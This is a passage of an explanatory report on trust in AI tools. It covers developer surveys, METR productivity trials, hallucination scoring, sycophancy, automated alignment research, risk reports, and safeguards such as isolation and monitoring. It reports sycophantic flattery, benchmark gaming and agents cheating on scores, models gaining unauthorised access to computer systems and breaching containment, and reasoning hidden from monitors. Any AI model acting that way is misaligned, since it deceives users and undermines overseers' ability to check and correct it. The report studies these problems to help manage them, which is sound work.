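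Measured trust can also change because different people answer the Stack Overflow survey. About 90,000 people answered in 2023 and 30,903 in 2026. Many programmers now put simple questions to a chatbot and visit Stack Overflow less, so those happiest with AI may no longer see the invitation to take the survey. Trust also varies by country. In 2025, 56 percent of respondents in India trusted AI tools, compared with 28 percent in the United States and 22 percent in Germany. If Indian programmers replaced German ones in a tenth of the sample, the share who trust AI tools would rise by 3.4 percentage points even if nobody changed their mind.

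Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells access to knowledge that people have checked. Its chief executive used the press release on falling trust to argue for "a trusted human intelligence layer". This interest doesn't cast doubt on the counts, but it is a reason to examine them rather than rely on the headlines.

### Why 87 percent in 2026 is not a recovery

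A year later the headline was the opposite. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the company announced that more than 87 percent of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, up from 31 percent. Between the two surveys it had replaced the scale from trust to distrust with a list of circumstances, and 14,304 people chose from it:

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
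| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

The 87 percent is the sum of the four answers that begin "I trust it". A programmer who reads every line of AI-written code before accepting it might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025. In 2026 she would probably choose the first answer, and Stack Overflow would count her as trusting AI even if her opinion had not changed. The new list also has no neutral answer, so people who neither trusted nor distrusted AI in 2025 had to pick a side in 2026.

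The most popular answer hardly describes trust as Lee and See define it, since someone who can easily verify the output has little need to trust it. A stricter count would include only the 23 percent who trust AI for many tasks, but that figure can't be compared with the 33 percent from 2025 either.

The new question is still more informative than the old one, because trust that matches reliability should vary with the task. People's use of AI is consistent with their answers. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 67 percent of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, where they can spot mistakes. Only 20 percent use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot systems that customers already use, where a mistake does more harm.

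### Whether programmers knew if AI was helping them

An opinion about accuracy is different from an opinion about usefulness, and programmers can be wrong about the second even when they check every line. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this in a randomised trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who had worked for an average of five years on the software projects in question. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as faults to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The researchers measured the effect as:

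S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

A negative S means that AI saved time. The programmers forecast an S of −24 percent, and experts in economics and machine learning expected even more. The measured S was +19 percent, after an adjustment for the difficulty of the tasks. For a job that would take 100 minutes without AI, the results work out as follows:

| Estimate | Minutes with AI |
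|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

Months of work had moved the programmers' belief by 4 minutes, when the truth was 43 minutes away from their forecast.

The programmers had noticed the tools' mistakes. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, most said they had to make major changes to its code, and they spent about 9 percent of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. But each programmer did each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never saw how long the same task would have taken the other way. They could learn from experience how long tasks generally take, and their forecasts of this were reasonably good, with a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times.

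This helps to explain how people can use AI heavily while trusting it little. A programmer can reject more than half of a tool's suggestions, say in a survey that she distrusts its accuracy, and still believe that it saves her time, although that belief was wrong for this group in early 2025.

The belief that AI speeds up programming may well have been right for other people. In the study by Becker and colleagues, the projects were large and old, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and the programmers knew them so well that AI could add little. With only 16 participants, the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. The researchers expected that more reliable tools might soon speed up even this group.

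### What changed by 2026

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took 18 percent less time with AI for the original programmers and 4 percent less for the new ones. Both uncertainty ranges include zero change. For the original programmers, the range runs from 38 percent less time to 9 percent more.

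METR considers its data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. The missing tasks were probably those AI helped with most, so the trial is likely to understate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which would have made programmers less willing to accept the inconvenience.

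These refusals are stronger evidence of reliance than questionnaire answers, because people gave up paid work to keep their tools. They do not show that the tools save time, since the first group of programmers had also believed they were saving time.

Other work by METR suggests that the tools were improving quickly. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for training an AI model, and each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models to work with. Those with Fable 5, the newer model, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. Nobody in this pilot worked without AI, so the result shows the pace of improvement and cannot be compared with the 2025 slowdown.

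Technical workers expect AI tools to become more useful, whatever they think of the tools' accuracy. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 of them how much more valuable AI made their work. On one version of the question, the median answer was 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. The median estimate for speed alone was 3 times.

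These estimates are probably too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest ones. Seven people claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two measures. METR could inspect the published work of two of them, and both had overstated the gain. Only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed took part, and enthusiasts may have been more willing to answer.

The programmers of early 2025 were thus wrong to think that AI made them faster, though this may have become true soon afterward. Such a belief can go from false to true from one year to the next because the tools improve, even if the person who holds it has learned nothing new.

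### What the public is worried about

Most people use AI for tasks that are harder to check than code, and pollsters usually ask them broader questions. Since 2021, the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Among American adults, 37 percent said they were more concerned in 2021 and 38 percent at the end of 2022. The share rose to 52 percent in the summer of 2023 and was still 50 percent in 2025.

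The timing of the jump in concern does not fit the idea that using AI disappointed people. The jump came within nine months of ChatGPT's release, when Pew found that only 18 percent of adults had tried it. By 2025, 34 percent had tried it, and concern was no higher. People could have become worried in 2023 because of what they read about AI, long before they had used it enough to see it fail. Some users may also have grown more worried after 2023 while others grew less worried, which a single national figure would not show.

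Concern about AI is a poor measure of trust in its reliability. A translator who thinks chatbots translate very well may be more afraid for her job than one who thinks they translate badly. If she found serious errors in a chatbot's work, she would trust it less and might worry less about her job. A parent might object to AI in schools no matter how accurate it was.

Gottfried and colleagues found that distrust of AI companies is common among American adults. This differs from doubt about AI's accuracy, because fewer wrong answers would not reassure someone who objects to what a company does with her data. A poll that shows a worried public is therefore weak evidence that people consider AI inaccurate, and a falling error rate may do little to change the poll's results.

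Among programmers, it is easier to separate distrust of AI from fear for jobs. The share who said that AI was no threat to their jobs fell only from 68 to 64 percent between 2024 and 2025, while distrust of its accuracy rose by 15 points, so fear for jobs can explain little of that rise. In 2025, Stack Overflow also asked why people might still turn to another person if AI could do most coding tasks. About 75 percent said that they did not trust AI's answers, and 62 percent had ethical or security concerns about the code. Respondents could give several reasons, so many must have had both.

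### Why people use tools they do not trust

One explanation is that checking is cheap. A person can gain from a tool that is often wrong if she can quickly tell when it is. Suppose a task takes h minutes by hand, checking the AI's attempt takes c minutes, and the attempt is right with probability r. If she does the task by hand whenever the AI fails, her average time is:

c + (1 − r) × h

This is less than h, the time it would take without AI, when:

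r > c ÷ h

When a task would take a programmer an hour by hand and she can check the tool's work in 10 minutes, the tool is worth trying if it is right more than 17 percent of the time. If checking takes 40 minutes, it has to be right more than 67 percent of the time. If she expects it to be right half the time, she should use it for the first kind of task but not the second. This assumes that her checks catch every error, and whether to check at all is a separate choice.

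The 48 percent who trust AI when they can easily verify it seem to reason this way, but checking can take a lot of time. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records of 300 million work events at 718 firms, comparing firms that adopted AI tools at different times. AI agents, which carry out longer tasks on their own, made coding more productive but slowed code review. Reviewers also left more comments and sent back a larger share of the changes. The reviewer is often a colleague of the person who used the agent, so a programmer may find AI quick and convenient partly because someone else checks its work.

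Employers may also be pushing people to use AI, though the evidence for this is thin. Stack Overflow found in 2026 that 79 percent of people learning something new wanted to improve their AI skills, and commented that everyone was being told to adopt AI. In 2024, only about 12 percent of respondents said a lack of executive support was an obstacle to their team's use of AI. Managers therefore seldom obstructed the use of AI, but this doesn't show that they required it.

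METR's trials suggest that pressure is not the main reason, at least for programmers who choose their own work. In the first trial, they were free to ignore the AI even when the coin flip allowed it, but they used it on about 84 percent of the tasks that the researchers checked on video. Some said they used it more than usual because of the experiment. The refusals in the second trial are stronger evidence, since the programmers gained nothing by refusing except being able to keep using AI.

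The remaining explanation is usefulness. In Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), over 80 percent of software professionals said that AI had made them more productive, and 65 percent relied on it at least moderately. Google sells AI tools to programmers, so its interest is the opposite of Stack Overflow's, yet both companies found heavy use. The first METR trial suggests that people's own reports of productivity gains may be wrong. But believing that a tool is useful can explain why people use it even if the belief is false, and by 2026 the belief was more likely to be true. The most convincing explanation for programmers' use of AI is that they find it useful and can easily check its work. In offices where managers count how often staff use AI, pressure could matter more.

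### Whether failures caused the distrust

Stack Overflow attributed the fall in trust in 2025 to programmers' frustrations with faulty code. In its press release, the company said that 45 percent complained about the time it takes to debug AI-generated code. In its blog post, it said that 45 percent complained about answers that are "almost right, but not quite", and that 66 percent were spending more time fixing such code. The figures may have been swapped in one of the two, but either way a great many programmers had seen AI fail.

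Stack Overflow's survey results don't establish that failures lowered developers' trust. The survey first asked about frustrations in 2025, so there is no earlier figure for comparison. It also surveyed whoever responded each year instead of following the same people, and it did not ask whether anyone had changed their mind. People who already distrusted AI may have been quicker to notice its mistakes or to complain about them.

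Programmers could also have seen more failures as the tools improved if they started giving them harder tasks. For example, a tool might get 90 percent of easy tasks and 50 percent of hard ones right. A programmer who gives it nine easy tasks for every hard one sees it succeed 86 percent of the time. The next version gets 95 percent of easy tasks and 60 percent of hard ones right, and she is impressed enough to give it equal numbers of both. Its success rate drops to about 78 percent. If she judges the tool by how often it fails, she will think it has got worse, although it has improved at both kinds of task.

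To find out how failures affect trust outside the laboratory, researchers would need to follow the same people over time and record the errors they encounter, the tasks they attempt and the trust they report. METR hopes to ask the same participants its 2026 questions again. It could then compare the gains they forecast for March 2027 with the gains they report then, which would at least show whether people who expected too much learn to expect less.

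## What did AI developers expect training and oversight to fix, and what do they expect now?

In 2023, several leaders of AI companies expected better training to stop most false statements by chatbots within about two years. By November 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was describing good behaviour learned in training as one safeguard among several in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Between those dates, developers removed some faults, reduced others and found new ones.

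### What company leaders predicted in 2023

In *Hallucinations Could Blunt ChatGPT's Success* (2023), Craig Smith reported that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped better training would teach chatbots not to "hallucinate", the usual word for stating falsehoods fluently. Sutskever hoped to do this by improving an existing step, in which a model learns from people's ratings of its answers. Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, wrote on Twitter in June 2023 that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025".

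Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a similar timeline the same month. Matt O'Brien's Associated Press report, *Chatbots sometimes make things up. Is AI's hallucination problem fixable?* (2023), quoted his forecast that the problem would be in "a much, much better place" in a year and a half or two years, and that people would no longer be talking about it. Daniela Amodei, president of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was less hopeful. She told O'Brien that a model that predicts the next word will get some predictions wrong. The linguist Emily Bender thought nobody could fix the problem.

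Altman's two years ended in June 2025. He was right that false statements would become rarer. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers tests of a model released that August, reports that 4.8 percent of answers from the version that reasons before it answers had at least one major false claim, compared with 22 percent for o3, an earlier reasoning model. But people were still talking about the problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, September 2025), a paper mostly by OpenAI researchers, says that hallucinations "persist even in state-of-the-art systems".

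Suleyman's forecast is harder to judge because "largely eliminated" has no threshold. At an error rate of 4.8 percent, someone who asks ten questions a day would get an answer with a major error about every two days. That is a large improvement on o3, but a user who doesn't know which answers are wrong still has to check them.

Newer models also did worse than older ones on some tests, although the trend across earlier models had suggested they would improve. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, it reported that the model made false claims in answer to 33 percent of questions about public figures, compared with 16 percent for the older o1. OpenAI observed that o3 made more claims overall, and so more correct ones as well as more false ones.

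Researchers were still studying the fault in July 2026, when *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested whether models can set aside a familiar association when the practical details of a question rule it out. Failing to do this is a different weakness from forgetting facts about public figures, so a model can improve on one and not the other.

### Why models kept guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern the model could learn. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the collection appear only once, the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage.

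Later training could teach the model to say that it doesn't know. Most benchmarks, the standard tests by which companies compare models, discourage this because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a model has probability p of being right, then:

expected score from guessing = p

expected score from "I don't know" = 0

If a test doesn't penalize wrong answers, guessing gives a model a higher expected score than not answering, even when the guess has only a 1 percent chance of being right. Developers who choose the model with the best scores will therefore tend to choose one that guesses.

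A test can remove this incentive by deducting points for errors. Suppose its designers want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above t. They can deduct t ÷ (1 − t) points for each wrong answer, so that:

expected score from guessing = p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when the model's probability of being right, p, is greater than the confidence threshold, t. When t is 75 percent, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so a model that is 60 percent sure will score better on average by saying it doesn't know.

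OpenAI illustrated the problem with results from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. The last two rows below compare the usual scoring with a deduction of one point per error:

| | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| No answer | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no deduction | 24 | 22 |
| Score with one point off per error | −51 | −4 |

The older model, o4-mini, scores higher under the usual method even though it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. So a company that trained its model to be more honest about uncertainty could fall in the public rankings.

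This explanation changes what a user should expect from the next version. In 2023, the leaders who made predictions assumed that the obstacle was technical and that developers would overcome it with practice. Kalai and colleagues think that part of the obstacle is how the whole field scores models, and that new hallucination tests will help little while the dominant benchmarks still reward guessing. They want the designers of those benchmarks to change the scoring. One company can't do that alone, but it can ignore the rankings and train for honesty, as OpenAI seems to have done to some extent with the newer model in the table.

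They do not conclude that the fault is permanent, since a model can always decline to answer. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) reaches a compatible theoretical result. A model may be bound to fail on some inputs, but these can be so rare that users hardly ever encounter them.

### Flattery and the update OpenAI withdrew

Users usually want fewer false statements, but they often like flattery. Researchers call flattery by AI systems sycophancy, which includes agreeing with a user's mistaken belief as well as praising bad work. It did not surprise developers, because Sharma, Tong and colleagues had found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Training on people's ratings can therefore make a model more sycophantic.

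On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulses so readily that OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the update combined several changes that had each looked helpful. One was an extra training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

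OpenAI's automated tests and a trial with a small group of users had both given good results before the release, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a release even when other results were good.

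OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 percent to less than 6 percent on a test it had designed to provoke them. An independent study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often. Both results can be true, because a model can be less sycophantic than its predecessor and still more sycophantic than a person.

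Cheng and colleagues also found that people rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. In most experiments on trust, a failure that people notice lowers trust, but flattery can raise it. A company may therefore never see falling sales or angry users when its model becomes worse, and has to look for the fault on its own.

### What training removed when researchers could measure the fault

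In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team that aimed, within four years, to solve the main technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, a much harder task than fixing flattery. Its first goal was to build an automated researcher about as good as a human at alignment, which means getting models to behave as their developers intend. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded it.

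Three years after that announcement, automated researchers reduced alignment failures, though on a much narrower problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults in small models whose weights anyone can download. The faults included sycophancy, deception, hallucination and concealing uncertainty. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read earlier research, wrote down a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes and received a score. It could then see the other agents' results and try again, for up to 48 hours.

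The agents tried to raise scores on three to five benchmarks for each fault. Chen and colleagues measured progress on a benchmark as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that goes from 60 percent truthful answers to 80 percent has closed half the gap to 100 percent. The agents' overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each benchmark, which multiplies the shares and then takes a root. If a method closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40 percent but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving the easy benchmarks and neglecting the rest.

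For all ten faults, a model trained with the leading method also did better than the untrained model on another benchmark, which the agents never saw. The methods Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in almost every case they reduced the fault in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. The researchers rejected any method that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. These results are good evidence that training can do more than teach a model the answers to one test.

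The faults shrank but did not disappear. In two runs on sycophancy with the complete system, the agents closed 23 and 29 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would survive lengthy further training on other tasks, which commercial models often go through.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The set-up favoured the agents, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the comparison as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents try many methods, and people refine the promising ones.

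They also tried the approach on a model close to a commercial product. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65 percent on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The approach used about 2,400 examples, at least a hundred times fewer than published methods for comparable stages of training.

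### Why a fault without a test is hard to remove

Chen's agents needed a score after every attempt to determine whether the last method had worked, which of the other agents' ideas to copy and when to stop. Without scores, an agent that tries 150 methods cannot pick the best one. OpenAI had the same difficulty with GPT-4o because nobody could quantify how much worse "slightly off" was than the previous version.

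Rare faults can escape even a good test. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 90 percent chance of finding nothing. Developers would then see the same perfect score before and after a repair, whether or not the repair worked. Chen and colleagues point out that some faults have no benchmark because they are new, or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to need one. Others may appear only when a model works on its own for days, so each attempt to measure them also takes days.

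Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal the company set in February 2026 for finding "jailbreaks", ways to trick a model into giving forbidden help. By January 2027, Anthropic wanted its internal method to find at least as many serious jailbreaks of its chemical and biological safeguards as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, but it met the goal in October 2026. Anthropic could tell that it had succeeded because the goal specified what to compare and by when.

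Some alignment questions have no comparable measure, such as whether a model is hiding an ability or whether an argument for its safety has a gap that nobody has thought of. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that automated research on such questions could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. The developer would then wrongly believe that the next model was safe. They argue that this could happen through honest mistakes, without the AI deceiving anyone.

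Measurement also creates a risk that a model can learn to do well on tests and behave differently elsewhere, so that its score improves faster than its behaviour. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders find it hard to tell whether companies' training has merely taught models to game the alignment benchmarks. Chen and colleagues found a mild version of this when agents worked on only one benchmark and the improvement did not carry over to others. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent), mostly by submitting the same method again in the hope of a luckier score.

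### Why people are bad at watching reliable machines

If training leaves some faults in place, people can try to catch them through oversight. In *Ironies of Automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why this is harder than it sounds, using factories and aircraft in which a computer did the work and a person watched for trouble. She cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep paying close attention to a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. People therefore watch a machine less well as it becomes more reliable, because there is less for them to see.

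Simple remedies do not solve this. Managers can make operators write down readings regularly, but Bainbridge noted that people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. Managers can install an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Staging failures would keep operators alert, but she thought this a mistake because operators would stop trusting the system.

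The person checking also loses the skill that makes her checks useful. Bainbridge described how experienced operators adjust a process with a few smooth actions, while beginners overshoot and correct themselves. An expert who has only watched for months may have become a beginner again, yet she has to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest. Bainbridge worried that the automation of her time depended on people who had learned to run the plants by hand, and that their successors would never acquire the same knowledge. A programmer who has always let AI write her code might likewise lack the knowledge to find a fault in it.

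Bainbridge's most troubling point is that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." Companies install automatic control because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then ask the operator to judge those decisions. If the computer considers more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can only check whether the result looks acceptable.

She still saw a use for oversight, and advised designers to make automatic systems fail in obvious ways, to have the machine show its targets, and to give operators regular practice. Her final irony was that the most successful systems, which need a human least often, may require the most spending on operator training. AI developers have also turned to software to monitor their models, which now produce far more work than staff could read. This spares people the boredom of monitoring but again raises the question of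 who notices when the monitoring software fails.

### What a low estimate of risk depends on

Anthropic has published its own estimates of the risk that its models will act against its intentions and cause a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk from the company's models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Two informal ratings are weak evidence of a trend, but the estimated risk rose, whereas people expect a product to become safer as it matures.

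METR reviewed the new estimate in October, and its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

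This reason for low risk becomes weaker as the models improve. The chance of a catastrophe can be written as three chances multiplied together, each assuming that the one before has happened:

chance of harm = chance the model tries × chance it is able × chance the safeguards miss it

Suppose these are 10 percent, 1 percent and 50 percent, so their product is 0.05 percent. If a later model's chance of being able rises from 1 percent to 50 percent and the others stay the same, the product becomes 2.5 percent, fifty times as high. To keep the risk at 0.05 percent, the developer would have to improve alignment and safeguards enough that together they cut it by a factor of fifty. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how two companies with the same low rating could have very different prospects.

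In its first review, in October 2025, METR also agreed with Anthropic partly because of Claude Opus 4's limited capabilities. In March 2026, METR again agreed that risk was very low but found some of the supporting claims weak. The October 2026 review was fairly brief, and the reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. Anthropic's argument also begins with capability, since the first of eight claims in its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. One limitation the report lists is that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow.

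Developers had hoped that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, would provide better evidence. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal for interpretability tools to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from seeking a full explanation of how models work to research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses every day, but the team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had reported a similar change of aims a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

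The need for such tools is growing because an easier method of oversight may be failing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A developer who expected oversight to improve steadily would have to revise that belief too, since a more capable model can make an existing check less useful.

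### How practice changed in 2026

In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic gained access to real computer systems without permission during tests and training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed its incidents to poor operational security and two alignment faults, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had already described both faults in reports on earlier models but had not managed to remove them.

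OpenAI slowed its work several times. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 7 August the company paused some work on its upcoming model, Astra, because early tests could not rule out that it was dangerously skilled at breaking into computers. By 18 August, when it published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI had stopped some reinforcement learning (in which a model learns from graded attempts at tasks) for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and testing its most capable models while it investigated a further breach.

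Developers give something up when they pause, so these pauses are stronger evidence of what they believe than their statements about safety. The pauses had two separate causes. OpenAI had learned that its containment was weaker than it had thought, which lowers an estimate of present reliability. It had also learned that its next model might be more dangerous, which raises the expected harm from a failure even if the estimate of reliability stays the same.

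In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out a new standard of evidence. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear regulators are familiar with the idea. OpenAI believes developers should produce structured safety documents before continuing any major round of reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. The main change is that a safety case requires the developer to give positive reasons to proceed, whereas previously work continued unless someone found a problem.

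The November document divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before it moves to the next. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes them in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026):

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Staff, in their ordinary work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
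| Public release | Individuals and organisations | Alignment, filters and later investigation |

OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, when a model has not finished its safety training. It therefore trains its most advanced models without an internet connection and monitors everything they produce. It also has its strongest models continually try to break out of this isolation, so that the company can find weaknesses before a model in training does.

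Monitoring had worked better than stopping. In September, software detected the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to examine it three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order from a central control system. If the control system breaks down, the output of OpenAI's most advanced research models also stops. This is close to Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems should fail obviously.

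In the table, OpenAI relies more on alignment after release, even though far more people then use the model and some try to misuse it. This order makes sense only if the reviews between stages can show whether alignment has become good enough. Those reviews use tests for known failures and replays of past work, so, like all tests, they can miss faults that nobody has thought of.

### Checking that loosens as the record grows

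Developers and regulators also have to decide when a system has performed well enough to be checked less. A pilot in Utah reduces checking on a fixed schedule. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes an AI system from Nolla Health that has been allowed to issue new acne prescriptions since October. It can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews decisions after they are made for patients 101 to 500. After that, a doctor checks a weekly sample.

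By the 3 ÷ n rule, 100 cases without an error are consistent with an error rate of up to about 3 percent, and 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6 percent. That much evidence may be enough for mild acne treatments but would be far too little for a drug that can kill, so a schedule that suits Nolla's short list should not be applied unchanged to other medicines.

The stages protect patients in different ways. Approval in advance can stop a bad prescription before anyone uses it. Review afterwards can only limit the damage, though it still tells the company what to repair. A weekly sample mainly detects whether the system has become worse. Suppose that after an update 2 percent of prescriptions are wrong and the doctor checks 20 a week. The chance of finding at least one error in a given week is:

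1 − 0.98^20 = 33%

On average it would take about three weeks to notice. If the system issued 500 prescriptions a week, about 30 patients would have received a wrong one by then. A doctor who knew about the update could catch the problem sooner by checking every case again for a while.

Checking a small sample helps with the attention problem that Bainbridge described. A doctor who approves hundreds of correct prescriptions in a row may begin to approve them without reading, but she can give 20 a week her full attention. Utah's schedule also lets everyone see beforehand how trust will depend on the record. OpenAI's reviews are somewhat similar, but its stages lead to wider use of a model whose safeguards change, while Utah's lead to less checking of the same task.

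### Whether developers expect less or protect more

A developer may add safeguards because its models are doing more tasks, even if it trusts training as much as before. If a model does something harmful once in 10,000 tasks, a company that runs 1,000 tasks a day will see one such event about every ten days. If it runs 10 million tasks a day, it will see about 1,000 such events daily. The company then needs much more protection, even though the model is just as reliable. OpenAI gives the scale of its research as one reason for stricter controls, and mentions using 10,000 agents together on a mathematics problem.

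Even so, developers seem to expect less of training or oversight alone than they did in 2023. Sutskever hoped that improving one training step would end hallucinations, whereas his former colleagues now ask the whole field to change how it scores models. Anthropic hoped for a dependable way to see inside its models and now uses a partial one alongside other checks. OpenAI has said "not yet" about alignment, which leaves room for improvement, but it has given no date. These revisions are sensible, because developers have reduced the faults they could measure and made less certain progress on the rest. They are also much smaller than the earlier collapses of confidence in AI research.

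Several mediocre safeguards can together support high confidence, but only if they rarely miss the same events. OpenAI's four layers are alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests or actions, and monitoring. These are less likely to fail together than four copies of the same filter, but one very capable model could defeat several for the same reason. How much developers have gained by combining them depends on how often the safeguards miss the same events, which nobody has measured well.

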